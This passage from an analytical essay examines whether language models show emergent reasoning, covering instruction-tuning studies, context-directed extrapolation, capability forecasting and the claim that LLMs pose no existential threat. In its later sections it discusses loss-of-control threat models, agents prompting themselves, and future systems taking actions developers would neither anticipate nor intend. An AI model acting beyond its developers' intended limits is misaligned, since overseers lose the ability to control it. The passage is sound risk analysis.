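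If models processed instructions entirely through the mechanisms they use for examples, the two sets of 20 heads should be nearly the same. The sets shared 7 heads in the models with 3 billion parameters and only 4 in those with 8 billion. Even 4 is more than chance would predict, since the larger models have about a thousand heads and two random sets of 20 would usually share none. Davidson and colleagues conclude that models use different but partly overlapping mechanisms for the two forms of prompt, which supports only a weak version of implicit in-context learning. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) restates the finding that the two forms activate different heads, and calls it an open question how models form representations of instructions.

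Their results are also evidence against Havlík's further claim that nothing at the level of neurons distinguishes instructions from examples. They found that function vectors from instruction-tuned models could steer base models, which suggests that the base models could already do these tasks once something selected the right one. This fits Lu and colleagues' view that tuning adds no new reasoning, but it fits equally well with the view that tuning helps people communicate with the model.

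### Comparing tuned models with their base versions

Three of the same researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, later tested the link more systematically in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models themselves so that they knew which tasks the tuning included. They started from Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), then compared the tuned models, which got no examples, with base versions that did.

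Lu et al. concentrated on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, where the scores of the tuned and base models had a statistically significant rank correlation. They report that the tuned models could solve only tasks that the base models could solve with examples. Both kinds of model did poorly when the researchers translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic. Both also did worse when neutral names such as "Input 1" replaced informative ones such as "Premise".

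One experiment by Bigoulaeva and colleagues comes close to making implicit in-context learning explicit. They trained a model to write solved examples of a task alongside its answer, then gave those examples to the base model. From the base model's results, they concluded that tuning generalises to new tasks. So a tuned model can turn an instruction into usable examples, but this does not establish that ordinary tuned models do anything similar internally. They also warn that the trained model's own answer might not depend on the examples it writes.

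The correlation is weaker evidence for choosing between the theories than Lu et al. suggest. A tuned model and its base version had the same pretraining, so under either theory one would expect them to do poorly on the same tasks. Agreement was closest on the BIG-Bench tasks, but every version scored about the same on those as the base model without examples, which the researchers had included as a control because it usually fails. Much of that agreement may therefore come from the models failing at the same tasks.

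The pretraining data for Llama-2 and Mistral are not public, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that the data may include some of the test questions. In another experiment, models did better on tasks closer to their tuning data, but the trend was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only two target tasks. The study tested no model above 13 billion parameters, so it cannot show what happens at the scales where many of the original jumps occurred.

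### Context-directed extrapolation

In a position paper posted in May 2025 and revised in October 2026, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues develop these results into a wider theory called context-directed extrapolation. In this theory, a model learns patterns, which they call priors, from its training data. The prompt selects the relevant priors, using examples for a base model or an instruction for a tuned one. The model then extends those priors to the new case. They offer this as an alternative both to the view that models reason as people do and to the view that models are "stochastic parrots" that merely string together probable words.

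Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue against the parrot view by pointing out that models can continue patterns made of random tokens. If A precedes B in such a sequence, a model that sees A again will predict B, even though it cannot have memorised the sequence. But Niu and colleagues found that models do this less well with tokens that are rarer in the training data, so the skill still depends on that data. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues concede that their theory and the parrot view are indistinguishable for base models. The difference appears in tuned models, which can solve logical deduction problems without examples. A tuned model can also learn from a prompt that "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity, and then interpret new uses of the phrase.

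They classify this as understanding, a level in a taxonomy that educators use, and deny that models reach the next level, application. A student who can explain what a verb is and recognise familiar verbs understands the concept, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unknown language applies it, because nobody has pointed out the relevant generalisation.

The theory predicts that models will invent answers when their training data lack the relevant patterns, or when the prompt fails to select them. It also predicts that models will make mistakes when a small change reverses the right answer. In tests on social blunders, for example, minor edits to a story can change a model's judgement. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite a similar weakness in base-9 arithmetic, where 7 + 5 is written 13. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that such an explanation could be disconfirmed if,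 for example, results stayed the same when the prompt changed. They report that existing evidence supports their predictions and does not meet their condition for falsifying the theory.

They hold that nobody can test for application without first ruling out both memory and extrapolation guided by the prompt, which may be difficult. Outsiders rarely know what is in the training data, so a defender of the theory can attribute almost any success to priors. Failures on altered questions are also inconclusive, because a model that reasoned imperfectly would make them too. The 2026 version restricts the theory to text-only models and excludes agents and tools, so it does not cover a system that can run a program to check its own answer.

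## What the dispute means for predicting capabilities and risks

Under Wei and colleagues' definition, small models can all lack an ability that a larger one has. A small model's failure is therefore weak evidence about a larger model, and developers have to test each new model once it exists. Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 paper suggests that prediction is more feasible. On their view, forecasters should measure something that changes smoothly with size, such as the probability of each correct token, extrapolate to the larger model, and convert the result into the score people care about. Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest measuring how a model answers a question alone separately from how it answers with examples or after tuning, so that better prompting isn't mistaken for a new ability.

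That separation helps to explain a score, but it can mislead someone who is worried about misuse, because nobody planning an attack would avoid giving the model examples. Scores measured with little help can also greatly understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done badly on a set of puzzle games, tripled its score once the surrounding software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With the new settings, it solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, had already warned that better prompts, tools and software can cheaply make a finished model more capable than its tests indicated.

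### From a smooth measure to a score

The conversion that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, from per-step accuracy to task success, is very sensitive to errors in the per-step estimate. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a forecaster expects the next model to get each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the model will complete 60% of such tasks. If the true per-step rate is 93%, it will complete 48%, and if it is 97%, 74%. On a task of a hundred steps, per-step rates of 93%, 95% and 97% give success rates of 0.07%, 0.6% and 5%. A small percentage error in the per-step estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The formula also leaves out a model's ability to notice and repair its own mistakes, which could make the real score much higher.

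Some of the same researchers later found that multiple-choice scoring makes performance harder to predict from training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how closely performance on each question followed compute in five families of models. They first used the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. On ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, this had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they instead used the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

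Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 10% and the wrong one 5%, with the rest going to other text. The model answers correctly. If a larger model gives them 20% and 30%, it answers incorrectly, even though the right answer has become twice as probable. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting how probable the wrong options will become, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible but have not done.

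They also found that the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, so a continuous metric can still be hard to forecast. This qualifies the advice of 2023, when switching to the Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. The two results are compatible because the earlier one concerned averages over whole tasks, which are easier to predict than the single questions in the later one. The UK government drew the same distinction in its discussion paper, writing that average performance over many tasks improved fairly predictably with scale, but that nobody could reliably predict which specific new capabilities a larger model would gain.

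METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has built its best-known measure on such averages. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons had doubled about every four months on the original chart, and the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The rise has been fast but fairly regular. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps, although the doubling time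 had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135.

A time horizon is easier to interpret than token edit distance, but the choice of scale still matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend therefore seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate, but even a perfect trend would not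 let a forecaster predict when a model will first manage a particular dangerous task, which is the case that Wei and colleagues' definition makes worrying.

### From no emergent reasoning to no existential threat

Tayyar Madabushi's answer to that worry is that the dangerous abilities are not coming, at least not from language models. He made the case in the University of Bath's announcement of August 2024 and again in a policy post of February 2025. The argument runs roughly as follows:

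1. The fear of an existential threat rests on the possibility that larger models will unpredictably acquire hazardous abilities such as reasoning and planning.
2. Tests found no such abilities. In-context learning, memory and proficiency in language account for what the models can do.
3. A model that works in this way needs explicit instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, so its users control it.
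4. Language models therefore pose no existential threat.

The University of Bath stated the conclusion strongly, describing the models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Tayyar Madabushi was a little more careful in the policy post *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. He allowed that "a completely different technology might present such a risk in the future", but saw no indication that this was likely or even possible.

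He also drew conclusions for policy. In the announcement he called it "premature to enact regulations based on perceived existential threats", and named fake news and fraud as the misuse to address. In the post he wrote that the danger propaganda poses to democracies "cannot be overstated", because anyone can now produce it in perfect English at almost no cost. He suggested that social platforms make posts less visible unless verified sources back them, though he acknowledged that this raises free speech problems. These concerns don't depend on the argument about reasoning.

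Gurevych's version is narrower. She said that the emergence of complex thinking skills "associated with specific threats is not supported by evidence", which allows that evidence could appear later, and she recommended research on other risks. She also said that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all". The experiments provide little evidence about that claim, because they varied the prompts and compared finished models but did not test how well developers can control what a model learns.

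Lu and colleagues note on their project page that the UK government cited their paper before the Bletchley summit. The government cited it in a footnote, with two other works, as evidence that models often solve complex problems with "overly-simple heuristics" that would fail on similar ones. It did not adopt the paper's conclusion about existential risk. On sudden new capabilities, it cited Wei and colleagues for examples and Schaeffer and colleagues for the view that the interpretation of those examples is contested.

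### Whether the conclusion follows

Some people fear sudden jumps in capability, and one of the roundtables at Bletchley was about them. Another discussed loss of control, which could be a concern even if models improve only gradually. According to the chairs' summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), current systems needed human prompting, generally failed at planning over time and posed no existential risk. This is close to Tayyar Madabushi's own description. But the participants expected future models to improve on these points, and thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from those models.

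The government's discussion paper likewise did not treat a sudden jump in capabilities as necessary for catastrophe. A passage quoted in the forum post *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper* described agents that might exceed human experts in fields such as weapons design or self-improvement. To cause a catastrophe, these agents would also need to have or gain some control over high-impact systems, such as military or financial ones. An AI system could meet both conditions after years of steady progress, though the government called the risk hypothetical and hotly disputed.

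More recently, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI systems able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The forecast was based on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. The forecast is open to doubt, but it extends a measured acceleration and does not require an ability to appear suddenly. The update also described that acceleration as very unexpected, so people may not foresee where a trend leads even if it is smooth.

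For the same reason, Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of the jumps is only partly reassuring. If a dangerous ability grows smoothly, people can predict it by choosing the right measure and testing often enough, but the model still acquires it. Small tests miss rare successes, so a low success rate can be dangerous well before it shows up on a benchmark. If a model succeeds at a harmful task once in a hundred attempts, a user who can check the results and try a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

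The step from needing instructions to being under control is, I think it is fair to say, where the argument is weakest, because

 a prompt can come from anyone. A malicious user can supply the instructions and examples that a harmful task requires. An agent's own software can supply them too. The UK government explained in 2023 how such software works: it prompts the model to make a plan for some goal, then prompts it again to carry out each step, giving it tools such as a web browser. At that time agents often got stuck in loops. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that models using in-context learning will never gain agency, since user input always limits what they do. But in an agent, most of the input may be text that the model itself wrote a moment earlier, and the person's contribution may be one sentence at the start.

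A model can also follow instructions and still exceed the limits people intended. According to the chairs' summary that the UK government published from Bletchley, future systems without adequate supervision might consider actions their developers would neither anticipate nor intend.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

The Bath announcement predicted that as language models grew, they would become more fluent and better at following detailed prompts, but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Since then, AI systems have solved problems that nobody had solved before, so they could not have been recalling the solutions from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI seems to have solved one of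 the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Like Tayyar Madabushi, many others expected less progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

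Todd attributes the error partly to not fully appreciating that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%. This is another example of the conversion problem, and it made the forecast too low. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress after 2024 would last, and had often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

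ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games on which OpenAI's settings made such a difference, bears more directly on the claim that models cannot master new skills without explicit instruction. The games have no stated rules or goals, so a player has to discover both by acting. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% on that setup in November. It scored 100% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves, a result Faisal (2026) also reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

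None of this shows that size alone produced the reasoning. Todd lists four sources of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and software for agents. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates the acceleration to about the time in 2024 when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapter alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning setting.

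On their project page, Lu and colleagues forecast that "merely continuing to increase model size" was unlikely to produce emergent reasoning. The record does not refute this narrow forecast, because developers did much more than increase model size. But the forecast cannot support the broad conclusion, because whether language models threaten anyone depends on the systems that companies build. Reasoning models were already available when Tayyar Madabushi published his policy post in February 2025, but he did not discuss them there.

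He could reply that skills from reinforcement learning are not emergent, because developers trained the models to have them. That is consistent with how Lu and colleagues treated instruction tuning, and it is reasonable as a point about prediction, since developers at least know which kinds of task they are rewarding, but it does not make the skills less dangerous. He would also have difficulty calling reasoning models the "completely different technology" that he allowed for, because Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues include "thinking models" among the language models their theory covers.

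A better reply is that the theory is restricted to text-only models, since feedback and explicit computation "can materially alter model capability" in agents and systems with tools. The ARC-AGI-3 results therefore probably don't count against the theory, because the model there acts, sees what happens and acts again. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of pure language models, attributes some of Astra's most impressive results to explicit symbolic models of the games, and asks how robust that ability is. His reading would also help the theory. But the restriction leaves little of the safety conclusion. The Bath announcement stated that people could go on deploying language models "without safety concerns", and many of the systems they now deploy are agents with tools, which the theory doesn't cover.

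The remaining weaknesses of current models give him some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so judgement will plausibly continue to lag behind mathematics and coding. But some dangerous tasks are also easy to check. For example, someone who tries to break into a computer system usually finds out quickly whether it worked.
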